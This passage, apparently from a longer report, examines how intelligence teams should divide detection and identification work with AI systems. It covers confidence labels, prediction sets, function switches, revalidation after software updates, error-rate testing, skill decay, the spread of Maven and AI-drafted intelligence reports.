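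The method needs a tree of classes, in which each specific type belongs to a broader one. It starts with the most probable specific type. If that type's probability is below a threshold, the method moves up to the broader class and adds the probabilities of all the types in it, repeating this until the total reaches the threshold.

Suppose a system can recognise eight models of vehicle: three tanks, two infantry fighting vehicles and three trucks. For a blurred image, it gives 40% to the T-72, 22% to the T-80 and 18% to the T-90. The two infantry fighting vehicles share 14% and the trucks share 6%.

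| Answer | Probability that it is right | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 40% | 1 |
| Tank | 80% | 0.47 |
| Tracked vehicle | 94% | 0.23 |
| Vehicle | 100% | 0 |

With a threshold of 90%, the system reports a tracked vehicle. With a threshold of 75%, it reports a tank. The last column uses Goren and colleagues' measure of how much an answer narrows things down:

specificity = 1 − log(models the answer allows) / log(all models)

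The label "tank" covers three of the eight models, so its specificity is 1 − log 3 / log 8, or 0.47. The measure is needed because a system could be right every time by calling everything a vehicle.

Raising the threshold cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the system only moves to a class that contains its previous answer. One image model was wrong 13% of the time when it always gave its most specific answer. With a threshold of 77%, it was wrong 4% of the time, and its average specificity was still 0.8. Goren and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,000 image classifiers, but not on users. They also provide a way to choose a threshold that meets a target accuracy.

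The tree has to match the decisions people make. "Tracked vehicle" covers a tank and, in a fuller tree, a bulldozer, so it may be of little use to someone deciding whether to move a convoy. Trees also work badly when the system confuses items on distant branches. If a fishing boat and a warship carry similar radars, a tree arranged by type of ship may give no answer more specific than "ship". A tree arranged by make of radar would give a more useful answer, because the analyst would know which radar to look for.

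If a team passes on a detection before an analyst has identified it, a broad label is suitable, provided that the report marks the label as the machine's. A broad label leaves more possibilities open than a single name does, but it can still influence an analyst who sees it too early. The software could hide the label and use it only to put the most harmful possibilities at the top of the queue, but analysts would soon learn to associate the top of the queue with danger.

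### Lists of possible names

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that grows when the system is less certain. It might contain the T-72, T-80 and T-90 for a blurred image of a tank, but only the T-72 for a sharp one. An analyst trying to tell models apart may find the longer list more useful than the label "tracked vehicle", because it shows which differences to look for.

Conformal prediction, the usual method, uses past cases to set the length of the list. Suppose a team has 99 images of known vehicles and wants the list to contain the right name at least 90% of the time. For each image, the team records the probability the system gave to the correct name, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. With n images and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the probability at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is 10%, so the cut-off is the 90th probability.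 If that is 15%, the system will list every name with a probability of at least 15%. For the blurred image, the list then contains only the three tanks.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested lists of likely answers that vary in length, in a randomised trial with people recruited online. Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the system's three most likely answers, and some saw a list of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they included the right answer about equally often. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the varying lists, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, but they were not always faster. The tasks required only fluent English, so the trial does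 not show how much the lists would help a specialist.

The 90% is also an average over all cases, so any one list can be much less reliable. The system's own figures give only an 80% chance that the right vehicle is among the three tanks. Lists for rare types can be even less reliable. If 90 of every 100 signals come from a common radar, the lists could include the right name for 98% of those and only 20% of the rest, and still meet the target. The 90% figure also stops holding when conditions change, because it depends on new signals resembling the ones the team used to set the cut-off.

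A list also omits the probability that each name is right, which an analyst needs when deciding whether to act on a name without checking it. A list of two ships, for example, does not show whether they are equally likely or one is four times as likely as the other. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out more generally that there is no settled account of how a person should best use such a list. The simplest way to show how likely each name is would be to put a probability beside it, but Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left probabilities out, so their results don't show what adding them would do.

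### Switches for each function

A team that stops trusting the names a system assigns near a port needs a way to turn off those names and keep the alerts. In adaptable automation, people choose which functions the system performs and change them as needed. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change itself, for example when it calculates that its names have become unreliable.

Separate switches work only if the functions they control can run independently. Drone pilots told Dorton and Stanley that they distrusted a flight control system because it had no partly working state. If anything went wrong, the system crashed the aircraft, but the pilots would have liked to keep it in the air by radio. A detector that stops whenever the identification software fails has the same fault.

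Switches also create risks. In one incident, a handler accidentally pressed a robot's button while its obstacle avoidance was off, and the robot went through a glass wall and injured someone. Each switch should therefore control one function, and the screen should always show what is off, who turned it off and when that setting expires. Settings should expire because people forget to change them back. For example, a ship's watch that turns names off near a port may leave them off for the rest of the voyage.

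An adaptive system avoids the forgetting, but it must detect when to change. Suppose it turns its names off whenever fewer than 14 of the last 20 that analysts checked were right. This rule would wrongly turn the names off about 9% of the time in the open sea, where the shipboard system's names are right 80% of the time, and wrongly leave them on about 13% of the time near the port, where they are right 55% of the time. The system would also need 20 checked names from the new waters before the rule measured accuracy there alone, and 10,000 intercepts contain only about 20 real signals. The watch supervisor knows that the ship has reached the port and can turn the names off at once.

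In the best experiment on a system that makes such changes itself, the system made them case by case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked 289 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants first judged 20 cases alone. The software inferred the rules they seemed to be using, and they corrected any it had got wrong. It then estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each of 20 new cases by applying those rules to similar cases with known answers.

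| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer, with its chance of being right and their own | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer first if the AI was likelier to be right, and after their own answer if they were | 76.7% |
| The AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right, with an explanation in every case | 75.4% |

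Changing the order did best, and it was the only arrangement that clearly beat showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The difference was about one more correct answer in 20. Withholding the AI's answer led to worse results than the other two arrangements when the person was more likely than the AI to be right but the AI's answer was correct, because people never saw that answer.

It is unclear whether the adaptation caused the improvement. Ma and colleagues had no group that always answered before seeing the AI, so a fixed rule requiring this might have worked as well. They also did not compare their system with controls that people set for themselves. For a team that already requires analysts to answer first, the experiment gives little reason to add software that estimates each analyst's ability. The software would need a long record of every analyst's answers, and Ma and colleagues warn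 that overestimating a doctor's ability could make the doctor falsely confident.

Answering first does not always protect a correct judgement either. In the meal-planning experiment, people's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion wrong on 203 occasions, and they switched to a wrong answer on 94 of them (46%). One participant in the income experiment described the opposite habit of thinking carefully and then sticking to an opinion. To enforce the rule that analysts must name a feature of the signal before changing an answer, software can keep the first answer on screen and ask for the reason.

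As a compromise between the two kinds of automation, the system could propose a change and a person could approve it. As the ship nears a port, the screen could read "Names were right 55% of the time here in tests. Turn them off?" The supervisor then doesn't have to remember to change the setting, and it never changes without someone knowing.

### Letting analysts choose how much explanation they see

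Explanations take time to read, and analysts differ in how much explanation they want. Hood tested this in two experiments with people who worked in intelligence, but only the second let participants choose how much to read.

In the first, imagery analysts counted four-door cars in blurred satellite images. Seventy-five began and 47 finished. Half received a single count from the AI, and the rest received a table of six statistical models with scores for working out which fitted best. The average error was 3.9 with the table and 6.1 with the single count. The monograph's text and statistics disagree about which group liked the system more. Its summary is the source of the finding mentioned earlier, that people felt they relied more on the AI when it explained more. The detailed results show the reverse, with felt reliance averaging 3.35 for the table and 3.72 for the single count.

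In the second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA counted errors in text. Half could choose between the simple and detailed formats, and 68% of those chose the simple one. Whichever format they chose, people with a choice were about as accurate as people assigned the detailed one. Hood suggests that having a choice made participants work harder.

Uneven dropout makes this hard to judge. About 89% of those with a choice finished the task, compared with 45% of those without, so the people who finished in each group may have differed in more than the screen they saw. The monograph also prints the same two averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for errors and for people's ratings of their own reliance, so one pair is probably a mistake. The difference in dropout is the stronger finding, since it suggests that analysts tolerate a system for longer when they have some control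 over it.

Offering a choice between the two formats takes little extra work if both already exist. A sensible default is the short version with a "why?" button. In the study of meal planning, people who saw text explanations rated the system as more reliable but also more complex. An explanation of a name should stay hidden until the analyst has answered, because it would reveal the name.

### Scoring a design against intelligence standards

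Buyers can compare whole systems with the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) bases the table on the nine standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which agencies already use to judge analysts' reports. A system earns points for describing its sources, expressing uncertainty, distinguishing evidence from judgement, offering alternatives, being relevant to the customer, arguing logically, explaining changes, being accurate and using visuals well.

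Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the scorecard as a design tool in *PADTHAI-MM*. They set a target score for each standard, then looked for features that would reach it. They applied this method to READIT, a prototype that groups and summarises documents for analysts writing a report. The basic version had only the features the task required, while the fuller version also let users open the original documents, see how topics were related and read about how the system worked.

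In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested both versions of READIT on 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security. The analysts had about an hour to find a terrorist threat in news stories about an invented city, some of which were false leads. The same project tested two versions of a face-matching system on 146 airport security officers. Its fuller version added the AI's confidence, a check on whether the identity document had expired and a page of details.

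| | Face matching, basic | Face matching, fuller | READIT, basic | READIT, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 21.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| General trust rating | 4.18 | 4.62 | 4.42 | 5.11 |
| Performance | 75% correct | 77% correct | Report scored 3.33 out of 5 | Report scored 2.82 out of 5 |

Users noticed the extra features and rated the fuller versions higher. General trust rose significantly only for face matching, and performance did not change significantly in either system. READIT was tested with 11 analysts on one version and 12 on the other, too few to tell whether the features helped. The true difference in report scores could be anywhere from about two points worse to one point better. In the much larger face-matching test, any gain in accuracy was small, and officers spent about two more seconds on each pair of faces.

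The face-matching AI was right only about 56% of the time on difficult pairs, and nobody told the officers its accuracy, so more trust in it was not obviously a good thing. Salehi and colleagues accept that the link between the scorecard and well-placed trust is still an open question.

The analysts also saw little difference in how well the two versions of READIT expressed uncertainty. The fuller version displayed how often words appeared and how similar documents were, but neither measure shows how likely a conclusion is to be right. A team should check that a system displays the probabilities an analyst needs, not just any numbers.

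A team considering a tipper should fill in the scorecard once for each function, because a single total, like a single trust rating, can hide a difference between functions.

### A one-screen specification

The specification below is for an analyst who receives alerts from the AI and identifies signals without it. It combines the features that seem most worth their drawbacks, but nobody has tested them together.

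| Part of the screen | What it shows | What the analyst can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | Intercepts processed in the past hour, last test result, and whether detection and identification are each on or off | Run a test, or ask the supervisor to switch one function | Incidents and calculation |
| Queue | Time, place, chance of being of interest, the team's threshold and current status, but no names | Sort, open or dismiss an alert with a reason | Incidents and calculation |
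| Main panel | The recording and the minutes on either side | Show or hide the AI's marks | One incident |
| Answer form | Blank spaces for a name, a probability and the likeliest alternative, with "unknown" as an option | Save a first answer, which stays on screen | Experiments, mostly with lay participants |
| AI's suggestion | Nothing until the analyst has saved an answer, then a short list with a probability for each name, or a broader class | Ask why, or change the answer and give a reason | Experiments with lay participants, and tests on image classifiers |
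| History | Who flagged, dismissed, identified or confirmed the signal | Request a second opinion that hides the first | Incidents |
| Report line | A draft sentence that separates what the system detected from what the analyst judged | Edit the analyst's part | Intelligence reporting standards |

Where the team's tests show that names are unreliable, the supervisor should turn off the suggestion panel. The commander's view can use the same record without the recording or the answer form, but it should keep both probabilities and the count of hidden detections.

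Every addition makes the screen harder to use. One user told Dorton and Stanley that a clean, organised interface would increase trust more than a better algorithm would, and complained of "bazillions of buttons and tabs". If seven parts are too many, designers should remove the suggestion panel first, because analysts can do the whole job without it. They should remove the status bar and the main panel last, because without them analysts can't tell that the detector has stopped finding things.

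## Revising the division as the AI, the team and the mission change

A team decides who detects and who identifies after testing one version of a system, in particular conditions, for a particular use. If the version, the conditions or the use changes, a good division of work can become a bad one even though nobody has made a mistake.

An update can change behaviour that its developers did not mean to change. Dorton and Stanley cite an incident in which Tesla cars began braking suddenly after an update stopped them relying on radar. Systems can also change without any announcement, as when new staff kept adding rules and parameters to a network management system from the 1980s.

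The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. A firearms detector failed in a school because it could not tell guns from school supplies. Adversaries may cause such failures on purpose, and military users said they would lose trust in an AI if an adversary could interfere with its sensor data. Freezing the software to keep old test results valid would also block the updates a system needs to adapt. Users of one threat classifier gained trust in it because it could learn from new intelligence on "targets that are always changing".

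A new mission can make an AI's errors more serious without changing its accuracy. If a ship that was only monitoring traffic begins to escort a convoy, people may have to take back a function even though the AI performs it as well as before.

### Trust that rises without evidence

Dorton and Harper described "buoyant" trust in a 2022 conference paper: people's trust in an AI rose over time because they assumed the system had improved. One user said, "I would have assumed the [AI developers] had done their due diligence," and also assumed the developers had started from the earlier failures. Dorton and Stanley point out that these users had no evidence of any improvement, so they risked trusting the system too much.

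The assumption has some basis, since developers do fix faults, but they can only fix the ones they hear about. Another intelligence user didn't know how to reach the people who maintained a system and complained instead to colleagues, who "basically just commiserated". A general belief that the AI has improved can also lead analysts to put more trust in functions that haven't changed. An analyst returning from six months' leave may trust both the alerts and the names more, although the developers worked only on the names.

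Drone pilots described the opposite habit. One had flown a system "many, many times" but would want to reset their trust in it after a software update. This is weak evidence of how pilots behave, because they were describing what they would do, and at most three of Dorton and Stanley's interviews were with people in aviation. Resetting trust after an update is still the better habit for a team to copy.

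A complete reset does throw away useful information, because most updates leave much of a system unchanged. A team can find out what changed by running a fixed set of recordings of known signals through both versions. For example, the old version might name 160 of 200 signals correctly and the new one 164. That net gain of four could come from correcting 14 names and getting 10 wrong that used to be right. If those 10 signals all come from a missile battery's radar, the update has made the system worse for anyone who has to avoid the missiles.

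The team should therefore list the signals on which the two versions disagree and tell analysts the result for each function. A notice such as "Alerts unchanged on 200 known signals, names worse on missile radars" gives analysts a reason to revise their trust in the names without changing their trust in the alerts. The team also has to add new recordings periodically, or developers may end up tuning the system to the old ones.

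### How many correct names are enough

Dorton and Stanley quote a drone pilot on what it would take to trust autonomous flight software completely: "A million [successful] flights, I guess." A team that wants to let its AI identify emitters without a human check can work out how many successful identifications to require first, and that number will be smaller than a million.

The number depends on the error rate that the team can accept. In the earlier example, where a wrong name does 100 times as much harm as a check costs, that rate is 1%. If a system's true error rate is e, its chance of getting n independent cases right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

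(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 cases without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. After 300 it is about 1%, since a system that is wrong 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a mistake only about one time in 20. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

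By the same formula, a million successful flights would support a failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only in similar conditions. One pilot complained that "We always run it in the same field" and wanted to see the drone fly in a desert and at different times of year. The cases a team counts must also come from the current version of the system and the waters where the ship now operates.

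The cases must also be independent. Three hundred recordings of 30 ships may provide little more evidence than 30 cases if the system tends to identify a given ship either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The cases should also be chosen at random, because the ships that are easiest to confirm later, such as those that sail into a friendly port, may also be the easiest to identify.

Whoever checks the names should not see the AI's answer first, and needs a source with a lower error rate than the AI is allowed. If the check is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect system will appear to make about six mistakes in 300 cases. The team should therefore review both answers before counting a disagreement as an AI error.

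A system that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, will fail the 300-case test about 78% of the time, because the test allows no mistakes. A team that wants to reject such a system less often can allow one mistake, but it then needs 473 cases to support the same 1% limit. It has to choose between the two rules before it starts testing. A team that repeats the 300-case test until the system passes will eventually approve a bad one. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

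Time is the larger obstacle. The detector in the listening-post example flags about 19 real signals in 10,000 intercepts. If the team handles that many intercepts a day and can independently confirm one name in ten, it gains about 1.9 cases a day and needs more than five months to reach 300. The 18th Airborne Corps used a 90-day cycle with Maven. If a new version arrived that often, the team would have about 171 cases when it had to restart the count. Even with no errors in those cases, it could claim only that the error rate was below about 1.8%.

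Known recordings can supply cases much faster, as in the seeded tests described earlier, but they may not resemble future signals. The team can also hand over one type of emitter at a time, starting with common radars that it has many known recordings of. People would keep identifying rare emitters, which may never reach 300 cases.

### When to take identification back

A team should need much less evidence to take a function back from the AI than to hand it over, because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than a wrong name. After handing over identification, the team should keep checking a random sample of names. If it checks 50 a month, it could return the function to people whenever at least two in a month are wrong. If the true error rate is still 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once in 11 months. If the rate has risen to 10%, the team will detect the increase within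 the month about 97% of the time.

Some changes should return the function to people before any errors appear.

| Change or warning | Why it matters | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| New version or new emitter library | The count of correct names belongs to the old version | People identify until the new version passes the test |
| New waters, or new equipment on the other side | The tests came from different conditions | People identify, starting with the unfamiliar types |
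| Two wrong names in 50 random checks | The error rate has probably risen | People identify until someone finds the cause |
| One wrong name that did serious harm, or nearly did | The same fault may happen again | People identify that type of emitter at once |
| Nobody has confirmed any names for a month | The team would not notice a decline | People identify a sample, or all the names if stakes are high |
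| The names now serve a more dangerous purpose | The acceptable error rate is lower | People identify until the system meets the new limit |

A switch for each function makes this change quick, but the team still needs people who can do the work. In the listening-post example, identifying the 19 real signals takes about 19 hours of work a day. A team that cut those jobs when it automated the function can't take it back immediately, and will have to pass on detections as unidentified until it finds staff.

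Finding the cause of a failure also affects whether analysts will accept the system again. A drone operator told Dorton and Stanley that the first step is to decide whether hardware or software was at fault. If nobody knows which part broke, the operator said, "trust doesn't come back" even when the system is working. A supervisor who restores a function should be able to explain what went wrong as well as show a new run of correct names.

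### When the truth arrives late or never

All of these rules depend on someone learning whether a name was right. A system could also use that information to calibrate trust. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) used an algorithm that learns from the result of each decision when to follow a person's opinion and when to follow an AI's.

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to learn from the payouts which one is best. In the contextual version, the best choice also depends on the facts of the case. The algorithm receives those facts and the opinions of the person and the AI, and predicts which answer will earn the highest reward. It marks each opinion as trusted if it matches that answer and distrusted if it doesn't. After the decision, it receives the reward and updates its predictions.

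Henrique and Santos measure poor calibration by the reward that a team loses:

T = total reward for the best possible decisions − total reward for the team's decisions

They tried the method on records of past experiments. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in videos of the bowel, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the maximum score for 8,619 diagnoses was 8,619. Doctors with the AI's advice scored 5,979, so T was 2,640. The best bandit algorithm scored about 7,858, which reduced T to 761 and raised accuracy from about 85% to 96%.

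Henrique and Santos report increases in reward of 10% to 38% across the three sets of records. But a different algorithm did best on each set, and one of the three scored about 4,380 points on the bowel videos, fewer than the doctors earned unaided. Nobody made a decision with the indicator on screen, so the results show what a person who always followed it would have gained.

The method also assumes that accurate feedback arrives immediately after each decision, and Henrique and Santos acknowledge that this is often untrue outside experiments. It is rarely true in intelligence work, where an analyst may wait two months for a photograph that shows which ship sent a signal, or may never find out. In the listening-post example, if an update cuts the accuracy of the AI's names from 99% to 90% and the first confirmation takes 60 days, the AI will have misnamed about 114 of 1,140 signals before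 anyone can notice.

Delayed confirmation also makes it harder to tell which version a result belongs to. If developers release a new version every 90 days and confirmation takes 60 days, two-thirds of the confirmations that arrive while a version is in use will concern the previous one. By the time a version is replaced, the team will have confirmed only the names from its first 30 days, or about 57 cases, which is too few to show an error rate below about 5%. The team therefore needs to log the version and conditions that produced each name, so that it can count a late confirmation for or against the right version.

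The feedback that does arrive may be wrong or circular. A second agency may report that the ship was a frigate only because it took the name from the first team's report. Henrique and Santos suggest that later work could use delayed or substitute feedback. A signals team could reasonably substitute agreement with an independent sensor or results on known recordings. A bandit algorithm that learned from whether analysts accepted the names would learn to repeat their mistakes.

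Waiting does not help with the mysteries described earlier, such as what an enemy intends. Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, notes in *From Reliability to Fit* that a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious pattern. Pfaff would judge planning and prediction systems by how well people and machines together understand a changing situation and adapt to it.

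That advice is sensible for planning but hard to turn into a pass mark. Pfaff accepts reliability as a suitable standard for identifying enemy vehicles. A team should therefore keep the 300-case test for names and not treat a good result as a reason to trust the same system's account of what a ship's captain intends.

### Skills that fade

Pfaff draws on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. People's skills may also decay until they are too difficult to regain. A military user raised this worry with Dorton and Stanley, saying "when shit goes down you need to know how to do it."

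Senior users in Dorton's interviews said junior colleagues could no longer recognise an AI's mistakes because, once the AI arrived, they no longer learned to do the analysis by hand. Similarly, among drone pilots, only experts who knew the flight software well recognised certain behaviour as a safety problem, while novices who watched the same flights were comfortable.

When a team becomes worse at checking an AI, the AI can look more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI misnames 4 of 19 signals a day, and experienced analysts notice 80% of its mistakes. They will report about three errors a day. If their replacements notice only 30%, reports will fall to about one a day, although the AI is no more accurate. A supervisor who relies on error reports might mistake this drop for an improvement and give the AI more work.

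The division of work determines which skills are at risk. In a tipper arrangement, analysts identify signals every day but seldom search raw recordings, so detection is the skill that fades first. Each analyst's hour of random checks per shift gives little practice, because at 20 unflagged intercepts a shift, an analyst would find a real signal that the detector had missed about once in 489 shifts. Practice sessions therefore need known signals, including faint ones, and someone has to choose and label them.

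If the team later hands over identification too, it could reserve some signals for analysts to identify. Doing this for two of the 19 real signals a day would take about two hours, roughly a tenth of the time the handover would save. Their identifications would also provide blind comparisons for checking the AI, though someone would have to settle disagreements between the two. Two random signals a day will seldom include a rare radar, so analysts also need old recordings of rare radars.

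The practice should cover the skill that senior users said was missing. An instructor might give each junior analyst 20 old signals with the AI's names attached, five of which are wrong, and record how many of the five errors the analyst catches. Analysts who know there are errors will look harder than on an ordinary night, so the result is probably an upper limit on how well the team would do in normal work.

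Practice with the detector switched off is more realistic, but a single analyst can read only 160 of the day's 10,000 intercepts and would miss nearly everything that mattered. The detector could instead keep running where the analyst can't see it, while a supervisor watches its alerts. The interview studies did not test manual practice as a remedy, so any figure for how much analysts need is a guess. A team can adjust its guess by scoring each session and practising more often if scores fall from one session to the next.

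### Maven's spread to new users and new jobs

Staff turnover is usually gradual, but a popular system can gain users faster than anyone can train them. The Pentagon had about 50,000 people using Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At least half of the September users had therefore joined since January.

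Use of Maven has continued to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of the commands it listed. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley*, a report on the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A supply officer can't decide which of the system's outputs to check by using a rule that one headquarters worked out for finding vehicles in satellite images. New users may also carry trust from one job to another because the system has the same name in both.

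*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. A single system is easier to learn. But if analysts used to compare the old systems' answers, they have lost a way of noticing errors and need another source to check Maven's answers against.

The acceptable error rate also depends on scale, and a limit that seems strict for one ship may be far too loose for a whole campaign. Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. He did not say how many of those targets the software had identified. If it had identified them all and nobody had corrected its mistakes, an error rate of 1% would have meant 130 wrong targets.

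Stanley also said that operational users take the process and "reconstruct" it to improve it. That fits the interviews, in which teams rearranged their work around what a system did well, but he was promoting the programme and gave no examples of functions that users had taken back. Under the Marine Corps order, commands are to name a lead for putting Maven into use and find that person's counterparts at higher and lower levels. Those leads could keep track of such changes and pass on each function's test results and error reports, so that users could do more than commiserate with their colleagues.

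### Reports written by generative AI

The tipper arrangement relies on a visible boundary between finding a signal and identifying whose it is. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, can remove that boundary. When a model summarizes a day's intercepts, it selects which signals to mention, identifies whose they are and draws a conclusion, all in the same text.

US intelligence has begun to use AI in this way. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in writing it and that the agency expects to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. Even if every statement in the report was correct, a single report is compatible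 with an error rate as high as 95%.

Ellis said that the AI co-workers won't "do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an intelligence report. Those two aims are hard to reconcile, because an analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion may anchor on it, as can happen when an analyst sees a suggested name before examining the signal. Ellis also expects the tools to compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. That check could catch a missing statement of confidence, but if the same model writes and reviews a draft, the review is not independent evidence that the draft is right.

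One sentence in a draft can combine several claims, as in this invented example: "The frigate left port overnight to shadow the convoy." Suppose there is a 95% chance that a ship left port, an 80% chance that it was the frigate if one did, and a 70% chance that the captain meant to shadow the convoy if both are true. The whole sentence then has only about a 53% chance of being right, but it reads as a single fact. An analyst can check the departure and the ship's identity against other sources, but the captain's purpose may never be settled.

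An intelligence user told Dorton and Stanley about losing trust in an AI that mixed primary and secondary sources, so that original reporting looked no different from commentary. A language model that merges ten documents into a paragraph can create the same problem, and the analyst may not be able to filter out the commentary afterwards.

A team can restore the boundaries by making the system work in stages. The system first lists the items it has found, with a link to each source. After a person reviews the list, the system suggests names and then drafts the report. This is slower than asking for a finished report, but it lets the team test each stage separately and turn off the ones that fail. The list has to come first because a system that writes it after the report may produce entries that match its prose.

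Omissions need a separate test because a reader can question a false statement in a summary but can't see what the model left out. Testers can put 20 known items of interest into a set of old documents and count how many appear in the draft. They should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or the team changes the model's instructions, since either change could affect all the stages at once.

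Faster drafting also puts pressure on the checks that follow. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* notes that an analyst may receive a machine-generated connection in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source validation or approval. It lists questions the agencies still have to settle, including how much confidence should accompany machine-generated findings and how analysts should tell them from human judgement. Some of the delay is surely bureaucratic, but some of it gives people a chance to catch errors, such as a fishing boat misidentified as a frigate.

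Training can improve some of the skills analysts need for this work. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and then judged another 40. The lesson pointed out typical flaws, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and warned against relying on any single clue. Half the analysts saw one set before the lesson and the other after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the improvement.

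Accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the improvement came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points. In contrast, similar lessons in earlier studies had made people more suspicious of everything, including genuine images. However, the interval for real photographs runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points, so the gain could be very small.

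The experiment tested whether analysts could spot AI-made images, which is a different skill from knowing when to trust an AI that helps them make decisions. But its method would transfer easily. A team could show analysts examples of signals its system named correctly and incorrectly, explain the pattern, and test them on new signals before and after the lesson. Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts immediately, so the team should test again some months later. It would also need new examples after each update, because a lesson about the old version's mistakes could teach analysts to look for errors the new version no longer makes.
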